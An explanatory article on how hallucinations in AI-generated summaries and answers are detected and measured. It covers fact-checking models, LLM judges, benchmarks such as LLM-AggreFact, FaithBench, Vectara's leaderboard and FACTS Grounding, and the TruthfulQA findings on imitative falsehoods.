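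Checking each claim separately is also expensive. According to *MiniCheck* (2024), by Tang, Laban and Durrett, a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 claims, so checking each against five passages takes 130 to 205 comparisons. The researchers wanted a small program that could check a whole sentence at once, even one that combined several facts.

Their main example comes from a broadcast about airline delays. A summary reports that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the transcript, the expert rejects the labour excuse but accepts the weather one ("Weather, I understand"). One of the four facts in the summary sentence is therefore unsupported, and a checker can detect this only by combining remarks by different speakers.

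To teach this skill, the researchers had GPT-4 write artificial documents. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported the fact only in combination, then wrote a passage that included both. Leaving out one of the two produced a very similar passage that no longer supported the claim. A model with 770 million parameters, trained on 14,000 artificial examples and 21,000 existing entailment pairs, scored within a point of GPT-4 on their benchmark. Running the whole test cost $0.24 with this model and $107 with GPT-4.

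Splitting sentences into claims before checking them raised GPT-4's accuracy by only 0.3 points and lowered the best MiniCheck model's by 1.4, at two to four times the cost. Splitting still helps an editor who needs to know which part of a sentence to correct.

### A language model as judge

The simplest checker to set up is a general language model prompted with the source, the summary and a question such as "Does the document support every statement?" The model can compare distant passages, recognise paraphrases and explain its verdict. A recent model would very probably reject summary B and point to the word "lorries". Including examples in the prompt usually helps, since written instructions rarely settle every borderline case. When Seo and colleagues included nine examples, 11 of the 12 models they tested improved.

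The model's own knowledge interferes with this method, which assumes that the model judges support using only the document. Peisakhovsky and colleagues asked four large models to list every unsupported statement in a summary, and the best reached an F1 score of only 0.67. The models often missed statements that were true but absent from the source. They also flagged details the summary had left out, although the prompt limited the check to what the summary contained.

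Qi and colleagues tested the first weakness with their altered news summaries, such as the one that called Belfast "a city of the United Kingdom". The judge had to sort 1,336 summaries into three equally common groups: no addition, a true addition and a false addition. GPT-4o scored an F1 of 0.46, compared with 0.32 for random guessing. Asking it to reason step by step barely changed its overall score, and it then labelled more of the true additions as faithful.

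The researchers read 30 of GPT-4o's mistakes. In 19, it had relied on what it had learned in training or treated the added phrase as coming from the source without checking. In another nine, it labeled a true addition false because it had too little evidence. Having the model look up passages in the source and in outside references corrected up to 11 of the 19, but raised the overall F1 only to 0.50. Every addition was a short description attached to a name, so other kinds may be easier or harder to spot.

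These results are for models from 2024 and early 2025. Newer judge models probably contain more factual knowledge, which should make them better at classifying an addition as true or false. It could also make them more likely to miss that the addition isn't in the document.

### Balanced accuracy and the main benchmark

Most generated sentences are supported, so ordinary accuracy makes a careless checker look good. In AggreFact-CNN, a test set of news summaries, 501 items are supported and 57 are not. A program that always answered "supported" would be right 90% of the time. Balanced accuracy instead averages the results for the two groups:

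balanced accuracy = ½ × (supported items accepted / all supported items + unsupported items caught / all unsupported items)

The program that accepts everything scores ½ × (100% + 0%) = 50%, the same as random guessing.

LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark introduced with MiniCheck, averages this figure over human-labelled datasets covering news summaries, meetings, answers based on search results and Wikipedia claims. It began with ten datasets and later added an eleventh. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, the leaderboard tests checkers without tuning them to each dataset, although its maintainers suggest that users explore such tuning in practice.

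| Checker | Method | Datasets | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | Questions and answers | 10 | 66.5 |
| SummaC (version without extra training) | Sentence-level entailment | 10 | 67.9 |
| MiniCheck (largest version) | Trained to check several facts together | 10 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4 | General model as judge | 10 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | General model as judge | 11 | 77.6 |
| nimble-v4-max | Decision model | 11 | 79.5 |
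| GauntletScore | Three models combined | 11 | 79.5 |

A decision model, a type that became common in 2026, returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The Qwen result is from *HalluGuard* (2025), and the last two results are from *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026). Hobbs and Hinson sell GauntletScore, but they fixed the system before the test and published its verdict on every claim. GauntletScore leads nimble-v4-max by 0.06 points, but the 95% confidence interval for its score is about two points wide, so the two are level.

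Because of the added dataset, the two groups of scores are not strictly comparable, but progress since 2024 has clearly been slow. Errors in the labels are part of the reason. Seo and colleagues reviewed a balanced sample drawn mostly from this benchmark and judged 6.7% of the items mislabelled and 9.1% ambiguous. A perfect checker marked wrong on all the mislabelled items and half the ambiguous ones would score about 89%. Correcting the sample also changed the rankings, with MiniCheck falling from second to fifth of nine models. Some later work, such as *FaithLens* (2025), uses the corrected data.

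### Equal scores, different mistakes

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's gpt-6-sol with five decision models. On answers and summaries that had to agree with a supplied source, gpt-6-sol and Perplexity's Decider both scored 82.7% in balanced accuracy. But gpt-6-sol missed fewer of the hallucinated texts (5.9%, against 31.5% for Decider) and wrongly flagged more of the others (28.8%, against 3.2%).

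Suppose each checks 1,000 texts, of which 50 contain a hallucination, and makes errors at these rates:

| | Hallucinations caught, of 50 | False alarms | Apparent hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | 47 | 274 | 32% |
| Decider | 34 | 30 | 6% |

A hospital where a doctor will review every flag might reasonably choose gpt-6-sol, but a company using it to estimate an error rate would get a figure that is far too high. Decider's estimate of 6% is close to the true 5%, but nearly half of the texts it flags are false alarms, which more than offset the 16 hallucinations it misses.

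Checkers with similar scores can also flag different claims. Godbole and Jia compared GPT-4 Turbo with a version of MiniCheck that scored about one point higher. On 5 of 14 datasets, both checkers flagged fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged. A developer who studies only the errors one checker finds may therefore misjudge what the system does wrong.

### FaithBench and the disputed cases

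Bao and colleagues built FaithBench from cases on which checkers disagree. Ten models from eight families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, summarized each source passage. Five checkers judged the summaries: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, two entailment-based models from Google, and HHEM, a small detector from Vectara. The researchers kept passages for which the checkers disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. Removing noisy passages left 660 summaries.

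Eleven annotators, mostly specialists in hallucination detection, marked spans as unwanted, benign or questionable. Each summary's label was the worst one given to any of its spans. Agreement in the first round was sometimes as low as zero but rose considerably after discussion. For the final labels, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 when only "consistent" and "unwanted" counted, and 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate category.

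Twelve checkers were then tested against the labels. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest balanced accuracy, at 57.7%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest, at 44.9%. The largest MiniCheck model scored 50.5%, about 24 points below its result on LLM-AggreFact.

Much of this comes from how Bao and colleagues selected the summaries. They chose ones on which five checkers disagreed, which almost guaranteed those checkers low scores. When two checkers disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so their average accuracy on disputed items is 50% however good they are overall. When five checkers split three to two, their average accuracy is 60% if the majority is right and 40% if it is wrong. If each is normally right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the average on such items is 56%.

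The other seven checkers, which were not used to select the summaries, averaged only 53.7%, against 51.5% for the original five. If their mistakes had been unrelated to those of the five, they should have scored close to their usual level. Some of the seven, such as GPT-4 and other versions of HHEM, were closely related to the original five. The MiniCheck models are less similar, though their training data came from GPT-4. The most likely explanation is that many of the selected summaries are hard for any checker of that generation. Some of the passages had been written to trick models, for example by combining two people with the same profession.

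The scoring rule also lowers the results. Bao and colleagues counted unwanted and questionable summaries as hallucinated and benign ones as acceptable. Their figures imply that about 30% of the "acceptable" summaries contain a benign hallucination. A strict checker that flagged every unsupported statement would get all of those wrong, which would limit its balanced accuracy to about 85%. The scoring rule alone therefore can't account for scores near 50%.

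The ambiguous items that Seo and colleagues set aside show the same selection effect. If items are chosen because some models reject the label, similar models will score badly on them. An item could enter the ambiguous group only if at least one of four strong models had disagreed with its label and three model judges had approved the reasoning. The reasoning model o1 was not one of the four, yet it scored 9.4 out of 100 on these items, where guessing would give nearly 50, compared with 85.4 on the clear items.

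FaithBench is therefore good evidence that the checkers of 2024 could not settle the cases they disagreed on, but it is weak evidence of their accuracy on ordinary summaries. Agreement between checkers is much more informative. In Hobbs and Hinson's test, two of the three models confidently agreed that 5,911 claims were supported, and 98.7% of those claims were, compared with 78% of all claims in the test. It makes sense for people to review the disputed cases, plus a sample of the agreed ones in case the models make the same mistakes.

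### Accuracy by type of error

Software can detect some errors without the source. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs*, describe a scorer that needs very little computation. It compares how common each word is in general with the probability a language model assigns it in context. They tested it on the error categories of FRANK and measured AUC, the probability that a faulty span is scored as more suspicious than a sound one, where 0.5 is chance. The scorer reached 0.65 for information from outside the article and 0.56 for wrong entities, but could not detect wrong pronouns or wrong links between statements. An invented name can stand out as unusual, but "Workers replaced the support, then engineers inspected the bridge" contains nothing unusual, even if the order of events is wrong.

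Stronger checkers have a milder version of the same pattern. Liu, Xue and colleagues measured balanced accuracy on five types of error:

| Type of error | gpt-6-sol | Best decision model |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts a known fact | 82% | 79% |
| Invented or unverifiable fact | 82% | 83% |
| Conflicts with or goes beyond the supplied source | 83% | 83% |
| Contradicts itself | 77% | 73% |
| Breaks an instruction | 79% | 71% |

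The error types come mostly from different datasets, so some of the gaps between them may be due to differences in the texts. In one dataset, all six models scored 12 to 18 points higher at detecting invented facts than at detecting contradictions of known facts, but another dataset showed no consistent difference.

Wording also affects how well checkers work. Godbole and Jia sorted claims by how many of their word pairs also appeared in the source. When an unsupported summary sentence closely copied the source's wording, the checkers caught it only about half the time. They also tended to reject supported claims that used very different wording. Checkers therefore often miss errors like the one in Summary B, which changes one important word in a familiar phrase, and are more likely to raise a false alarm over a careful paraphrase like Summary A.

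Longer passages make a small error even easier to miss. In AggreFact-CNN, each item is a whole summary of about three sentences. Used alone, two of the commercial models in Hobbs and Hinson's system accepted 97 to 98% of the faithful summaries but caught only 33 to 37% of the faulty ones. The combined system caught 33 of the 57 faulty summaries (58%). It correctly judged 15 summaries that one of the single models had got wrong, and eight of those corrections depended on checking one sentence at a time. MiniCheck found little benefit from splitting, but most of its items were already single sentences.

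The count of 57 is doubtful. When Seo and colleagues reviewed 47 AggreFact-CNN summaries labelled unsupported, at most 21 kept that label. The reviewers had seen models' arguments against the labels, which may have influenced them. Even so, some of the 24 "faulty" summaries that the combined system accepted may have been faithful.

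## What a published hallucination rate measures

In late 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) ranked Google's Gemini 3 Pro fourth of 15 models on a test of whether answers stay within a supplied document. At about the same time, Vectara, a company that sells search and hallucination-detection software, found hallucinations in 13.6% of the model's summaries and left it out of a list of the 25 best models. The two tests used different documents, tasks and rules for what counted as a failure. Any of these differences can change a published rate by several percentage points.

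### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara gives each model a set of articles to summarise. Vectara's detector, HHEM (the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model), scores every summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, so a summary with one wrong date counts as much as one that is mostly invented.

The original leaderboard, from 2023, used about 1,000 articles from sources such as BBC News, CNN and Wikipedia. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median length was about 217 words and that a quarter of the articles had 42 words or fewer. Models' scores eventually clustered near the top, so Vectara replaced the set with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, including legal, medical, financial and technical texts.

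Rates on the new set are much higher, so one model's old figure isn't comparable with another model's new one. The new set is also larger, which reduces the margin of sampling error for a 5% rate from about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 articles to about 0.5 with 7,700.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, had the lowest rate at launch, 3.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%. These figures are from late 2025, and developers have released newer models since.

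The prompt limits models to information in the passage and includes the line "Do not infer." A model that adds a politician's title therefore breaks the rules, even if the title is correct.

Models can also decline to summarise an article. Vectara excludes refusals from the hallucination rate and publishes the share of articles each model answered. Suppose a model would hallucinate on 10 of 100 articles but refuses five of those ten. Its published rate is then 5 out of 95, or 5.3%. Vectara's top 25 includes only models that answered at least 95% of the time, but the model in this extreme example would meet that condition even though its refusals nearly halved its rate.

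### Longer summaries fail more often

Vectara found that rates generally rose with the length of the article. Part of the reason may be that long articles are harder to summarise, but longer summaries would have higher rates even if every sentence were equally reliable. If each sentence is faithful with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance that all n sentences are faithful is pⁿ. For p = 0.98:

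| Sentences in the summary | Summaries that are fully faithful | Published hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 2% |
| 3 | 94% | 6% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |
| 20 | 67% | 33% |

Vectara's new prompt limits a summary to 20% of the article's length. That is 43 words, or about two sentences, for a 217-word article, and roughly 20 sentences for a 2,000-word one. The same model could therefore have a hallucination rate of 4% on the short articles and 33% on the long ones, even if its chance of making an error in each sentence stayed the same.

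The effect can also reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose one model writes three-sentence summaries, 5% of which contain one wrong sentence, and another writes eight-sentence summaries, 10% of which contain one wrong sentence. The second model has twice the published rate, but 1.3% of its sentences are wrong, compared with 1.7% of the first model's. Vectara publishes the average length of each model's summaries, which helps readers adjust for length.

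Some documents lead to more errors than others, so errors are not independent. If all the errors fall in the summaries of a fifth of the documents, where 10% of sentences are wrong, 98% of sentences are still faithful overall. But 89% of eight-sentence summaries are fully faithful, compared with 85% if errors were independent.

### FaithJudge

Tamber and colleagues, most of whom worked at Vectara, doubted that HHEM was accurate enough. They tested its open version on four sets of human-labelled summaries, where its balanced accuracy averaged 65.8%. GPT-4o averaged 77.4% with the best prompt they tried.

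Their alternative, FaithJudge, gives the judging model human-annotated summaries of the same passage as examples. FaithBench, the collection of disputed cases by Bao and colleagues, has summaries of each passage by ten models. When the judging model evaluates one summary, it gets the other nine, with the spans that people marked as hallucinated. These examples show which details of the passage other models got wrong and how strict the annotators were.

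With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84%, against 68.8% for the best checker without such examples. It caught 322 of 396 summaries with an unwanted hallucination (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 sound ones (13%). These figures exclude summaries that people had labelled benign or questionable. When both groups were counted as hallucinated, on a slightly smaller set of passages, balanced accuracy was 77.6%.

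FaithJudge needs human annotations for every article, so it can compare new models on old articles but can't check a summary of a new document. The researchers applied it to 511 requests. These comprised 72 FaithBench passages and three tasks from RAGTruth, an older dataset with human labels: summarising articles, answering questions from supplied passages, and describing a business from a table of data. The table gives the percentage of responses that were hallucinated or otherwise invalid:

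| | FaithBench summaries | RAGTruth summaries | Questions | Business descriptions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental) | 25 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 7.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44 | 9 | 6 | 15 | 14.9 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 15.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39 | 15 | 9 | 13 | 16.0 |
| Phi-4 | 44 | 8 | 4 | 25 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 | 13 | 12 | 51 | 28.4 |

The overall rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Gemini's rate ranges from 1% on questions to 25% on FaithBench, and including more FaithBench passages would have raised every model's overall rate. All these rates are also probably higher than they would be on ordinary documents, because the researchers kept only RAGTruth sources for which people had found a hallucination in at least one earlier model's response.

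### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

Even a good checker can give a misleading rate when errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 summaries are faulty, and a checker catches 80% of faulty summaries and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. On average, it flags 40 faulty summaries and 47.5 sound ones. The reported rate is therefore 8.75%, although the true rate is 5%. About 54% of the flags are wrong.

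If t is the true rate, s the share of faulty summaries the checker catches and f the share of sound ones it wrongly flags, the reported rate r is

r = t × s + (1 − t) × f

Rearranging this gives the correction:

t = (r − f) / (s − f)

Here (8.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 5%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

False alarms also make improvement look smaller. If the true rate in this example fell from 5% to 1%, the reported rate would fall only from 8.75% to 5.75%. Even if every summary were sound, the checker would still flag 5% of them.

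Vectara reported a hallucination rate of 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so HHEM can hardly have wrongly flagged more than 3.3% of that model's sound summaries. The rate doesn't measure how many faulty summaries HHEM missed. If HHEM caught half of the faulty summaries and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be 6.6%. If it caught half and wrongly flagged 2% of sound summaries, the true rate would be 2.7%. Catching only half is plausible, since the open version averaged 65.8% balanced accuracy, but the leaderboard now uses a commercial version that may be better.

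The correction works only if s and f were measured on the same kind of material as the rate being corrected. Using FaithJudge's error rates on FaithBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro's hallucination rate there falls from 25% to about 17% after correction. Applying the same error rates to its 9% on RAGTruth summaries gives −6%, which is impossible. FaithJudge must therefore raise fewer false alarms on the RAGTruth articles, and correcting the 9% figure requires people to label a sample of them.

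If s and f were the same for every model, the correction would change the rates but not the models' ranking. But s and f probably differ between models, because checkers tend to wrongly flag faithful summaries that reword the source heavily. A model that copies more of the article could then rank higher without making fewer errors.

### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding, from Google DeepMind, tests a wider range of requests than Vectara's leaderboard. According to LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, the benchmark has 1,719 examples, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to answer only from that document. In one example, a user who has read about robots that wash skyscraper windows asks how they work and what they mean for the people who do the job now. Others ask for a summary or a rewrite of the document.

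The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes a two-step judging process. Judge models first decide whether the response properly addresses the request, then whether the document fully supports it. The score is the percentage of responses that pass both steps. Subtracting it from 100 doesn't give a hallucination rate, because some of the failures are faithful answers that don't properly address the request.

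The table shows results from December 2025 for the second version of the test. The 95% margins of error are about 2 points, or 3 for Claude Opus 4.5 and o4-mini. The last column, the "FACTS Score", averages this test with three others, which cover questions about images, questions answered from memory and questions that need a web search.

| | FACTS Grounding | FACTS Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 62.1 |
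| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 68.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 49.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 50.5 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 52.0 |
| o4-mini | 29.3 | 37.6 |

Gemini 3 Pro has the best overall score but scores five points lower than its predecessor on documents. Its lead comes mainly from its scores on memory and web search, so the overall score is a poor guide for someone who wants a contract summarised.

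Scores can also change sharply between releases. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points lower than GPT-5. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led the grounding test with 76.2, according to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko.

Changing the judges probably matters just as much. For the second version, Cheng and colleagues kept the first version's prompts but replaced the judge models. LLM Stats lists scores of 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, apparently from the first version. On the second version, Pro scored 74.2% and Flash 69.9%. The releases tested may have differed, but the new judges seem the most likely reason for the drops of about 14 and 15 points.

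### The broadcasters' audit of news answers

The most widely quoted figure of this kind comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC on how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. Their journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

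They found a significant issue in 45% of the answers. This rate is much higher than the others because it covers many more kinds of fault. Library Learning Space reports that 31% of answers had serious problems with sourcing, such as missing or misleading attribution, and 20% had major problems with accuracy. These shares add up to 51%, which is 6 points above the overall 45%, so at least 6% of answers had both.

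An answer without an attribution can be entirely true, so 20% is closer to a hallucination rate than 45%. But the 20% includes outdated information, which an assistant may have copied faithfully from an old article. The assistants had no supplied document to stick to, so the audit measured the whole service, including how well it found and credited its sources.

Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%. Gemini models were at or near the top of FACTS Grounding two months later, but in that test models are given the document and don't have to link to or credit news outlets.

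The study found some improvement compared with a BBC audit from February 2025. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 the October 2025 figures were still the ones being cited, for example in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

### Why rankings disagree

Some disagreement comes from the scoring rules. Declining difficult requests doesn't raise a model's hallucination rate in Vectara's scoring, but the model fails those requests in FACTS Grounding. A short summary of a few safe facts can score well with HHEM, while the FACTS judges may mark it as not answering the question.

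A model's hallucination rate depends on the task, even when the scoring rules are the same. Among the 12 models that Tamber and colleagues list for FaithJudge, Microsoft's Phi-4 tied for second on RAGTruth summaries but came eleventh on business descriptions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came last on the summaries and fourth on the descriptions. Some of this is chance, since each task has only 150 items, but Phi-4's rate was three times as high on the descriptions (25%) as on the summaries (8%).

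Different judges can also give very different rates for the same responses. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge all 511 responses from each of the three:

| | Judged by o3-mini | Judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judged by Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.2% | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| o3-mini | 12.5% | 5.7% | 18.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.5% | 14.1% | 21.5% |

The rate for o3-mini more than triples between the most lenient judge and the strictest. No judge ranked itself above a model that the other two ranked higher, so bias towards their own summaries doesn't explain the differences. The order is also fairly stable, with Llama always last. One judge's ranking is therefore more trustworthy than its percentages, at least where the gaps are large.

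Small gaps between models' hallucination rates mean little. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranks above GPT-4o on FaithJudge's list because it had five fewer bad responses out of 511, a difference well within sampling error.

Tamber and colleagues also compared two automatic rankings of the ten FaithBench models with the ranking from human labels. Of the 45 pairs of models, FaithJudge reversed six and Vectara's HHEM leaderboard reversed 16, while a random order would reverse about half. The comparison gives FaithJudge an advantage, because FaithJudge used human labels for the same passages, whereas HHEM's ranking came from the leaderboard's own articles.

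### Do reasoning models summarise less faithfully?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps with mathematics and programming. Several of the models above 10% on Vectara's new set are reasoning models. Vectara had earlier found that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3. This comparison is more useful because DeepSeek trained both from the same base model, so they start with much the same knowledge.

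Reasoning models don't do consistently worse on the other tests, so reasoning alone doesn't make a model unfaithful. On FACTS Grounding, o3 and o4-mini had the two lowest scores of the 15 models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, another reasoning model, had the highest. Gemini 2.5 Pro also came first on FaithJudge's list, and o3-mini came fourth. The judge for that list was o3-mini itself, but Gemini 2.0 Flash rated o3-mini even more favourably than o3-mini did.

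Vectara's launch post reports the high rates without explaining them, but there are several plausible causes. A model that has worked through an article may include its own conclusions, which Vectara's prompt forbids even when they are correct. Training that rewards correct answers to mathematical problems doesn't specifically teach a model to leave out information from outside the article. Longer summaries would also raise the rate, and heavier rewording could cause more false alarms.

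Human annotation could help separate these explanations. If people labelled the flagged summaries from R1 and V3 as Bao and colleagues did, they would mark correct conclusions and background knowledge as benign additions, and false alarms as summaries with nothing wrong. If most of R1's extra flags marked false statements, its higher rate would be a much more serious problem for people who rely on its summaries.

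## Why some false statements are more likely than others

A 2020 system invented a UKIP leader called Nigel, a mistake that many readers could have predicted. A model picks likely words, so its errors also tend to be likely ones. How an error arises affects whether repeated errors vary or all tend in the same direction.

### Where errors in summaries come from

Ji and colleagues list causes of hallucination in both the training data and the model. The main data problem is mismatched training pairs like XSum's, whose reference summaries contain details missing from the articles. WikiBio, another such dataset, pairs the fact box of a Wikipedia article with the article's first sentence. In 62% of cases, the sentence includes something the box does not.

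Ji and colleagues cite research that found hallucination even when sources and references matched closely. Many summarisers of the time had an encoder, which converts the source into numbers, and a decoder, which uses those numbers to write the summary. An encoder can learn a false correlation, and a decoder can draw on the wrong part of the source. The software may also choose at random among several likely words, which makes text more varied but tends to increase hallucination.

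Exposure bias is a mismatch between training and use. In training, the model usually predicts each word from the correct words before it. In use, it continues from its own words, including any mistakes, so one error can lead to others. Models trained on large amounts of general text also store facts from it and may favour these over the source.

The table applies each cause to the invented Mill Bridge report, in which a lorry damages a support, workers replace it and the bridge reopens to cars. Ji and colleagues link wrong attention to mixed-up facts, and stored knowledge to added information. The links to other types of error are inferences from how each cause works.

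| Cause | Possible error | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched training pairs | "The 90-year-old Mill Bridge has reopened." | Extrinsic |
| False correlation in the encoder | "Mill Bridge collapsed in March", if most damaged bridges in the training data collapsed | Mostly intrinsic |
| Decoder uses the wrong part of the source | "Engineers replaced the support." | Intrinsic |
| Random choice of words | "Mill Bridge closed in May." | Either |
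| Exposure bias | "The council demolished Mill Bridge and is now building a new one." | Either, more often late in a long text |
| Stored knowledge | "Mill Bridge, which crosses the Avon, has reopened", if the model has learned about another Mill Bridge | Mostly extrinsic |

Random word choice comes closest to producing scattered errors. Mismatched source-summary pairs in the training data and the model's stored knowledge tend to make many summaries add the same kinds of unsupported information. If a falsehood is common in the training text, a model may repeat it because it has learned that text well.

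### TruthfulQA

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) use the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely in the text a model was trained on. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The model also gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123, which is 152,643, but it made that error because it had failed to learn multiplication, not because it was repeating a popular belief.

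TruthfulQA contains 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, conspiracies and fiction. Some people would answer each question wrongly because of a misconception. The researchers tried the first batch on the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and discarded the questions it consistently answered correctly. This left 437 "filtered" questions. They then used what they had learned to write another 380, which they did not test on the model.

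An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" was truthful. Evaluators who didn't know which model had written an answer gave it one of 13 labels, each with a fixed score from 0 to 1. "Mostly true" scored 0.9, a mixture of true and false scored 0.1, and any answer that scored at least 0.5 counted as truthful. Because a model could get a perfect truth score by never answering, the evaluators also judged whether each answer was informative.

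The largest GPT-3 gave the best model result, with 58% of its answers true, compared with 94% for one human participant. Its "helpful" prompt told it to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The participant answered 250 of the questions, with internet access and a suggested limit of two minutes each.

GPT-3 scored only 20% with the ordinary prompt. The helpful prompt raised that score much more than it raised the share of answers that were both true and informative, which went from 18% to 21%. The participant's share was 87%. The helpful prompt mostly made GPT-3 decline more questions.

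### Were larger models less truthful?

Larger models generally did worse on TruthfulQA, although they usually do better on language tests. The table gives percentages for GPT-3 with the ordinary prompt. The last column is the share of informative answers that were also true.

| Parameters | True | Informative | True and informative | Informative answers that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0 | 72.7 | 14.2 | 20 |
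| 1.3 billion | 31.9 | 86.3 | 19.3 | 22 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6 | 95.5 | 19.3 | 20 |
| 175 billion | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 | 19 |

GPT-3's informative answers were about equally likely to be true at every model size. The smallest version scored higher for truth largely because its answers often didn't address the question. When asked about the smashed mirror, it answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light.

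A multiple-choice version of the test gives better evidence that larger models assigned more probability to false answers. Lin and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to a set of true and false answers, so a model could not score well by being vague. GPT-J, a publicly available model similar to GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters, was 12% less truthful than a related model with 125 million.

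Their explanation has four premises:

1. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to text like its training text.
2. For some questions, that text favours a false answer over the true one.
3. A model that matches the text more closely will therefore give the false answer more probability.
4. Larger models match their training text more closely.

If all four premises hold, larger models should repeat more popular falsehoods even as they get better at arithmetic. The second premise is the weakest. Lin and colleagues inferred it from the models' answers rather than counting how often each claim appeared in the training text. Many web pages mention a superstition only to reject it.

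To test this explanation, TruthfulQA first changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia. GPT-3 wrongly said that fortune cookies originated in China, but correctly said that chocolate chip cookies originated in the United States. Larger models did better on these control questions in every model family, so the form of the original questions was probably not what confused them.

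They also reworded the original questions. GPT-3 answered both wordings by saying that a goldfish has a three-second memory, and larger models still did worse overall. A model trained on the human ratings scored these answers, so this evidence is a little weaker.

### Did the filter produce the result?

Removing questions that the largest GPT-3 answered correctly was bound to lower its score. It could also make that model look worse than smaller ones even if size had no effect. The 380 unfiltered questions help to test this. The table gives average truth scores from 0 to 1:

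| | All questions | Unfiltered questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million | 0.330 | 0.378 |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 0.309 | 0.316 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 0.236 | 0.258 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 0.209 | 0.284 |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million | 0.385 | 0.384 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 0.261 | 0.287 |

The trend also appears without the filter, though the filter exaggerated it. On unfiltered questions, the largest GPT-3 scored higher than the 6.7-billion-parameter version but still well below the smallest. GPT-J, which was not used in the filtering, also scored lower than its smaller relative. This evidence is imperfect because the researchers wrote the unfiltered questions after learning what kinds of questions GPT-3 got wrong, and small models still got credit for empty answers.

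Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might misunderstand a question. When asked what broomsticks can be used for, GPT-3 answered "flying". It may have been describing stories about witches, but the answer was false under the test's standard of literal truth about the real world.

### What happened to the test

Lin and colleagues later added results for newer models from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Among the largest of these, the trend reversed, and multiple-choice scores rose with size. The rise was so slow that, if it continued in a straight line, an OpenAI model with 10²⁰ parameters would score 48%, against 95% for people. The researchers expected faster progress in practice.

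*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, published in January 2025, describes a revision of the test by its creators. Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably came close to human performance on the revised version, and the most capable models now tended to score highest. Training after the initial stage, which often targets truthfulness, explains part of the improvement. But scores also seemed to rise with size in models without that training, contrary to the original prediction. Newer training text may contain fewer myths, or larger models may be better at recognising when a question calls for a factual answer.

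The revision removed a shortcut in the multiple-choice version. Each question had one correct answer and several false ones, some of which paraphrased each other. If one option has Walt Disney's body frozen and another has it in suspended animation, a test-taker can guess that neither is the single correct answer. The new version offers one true and one false answer of similar form and length. Models' scores on the two versions correlated closely, which suggests that the shortcut had not helped them much.

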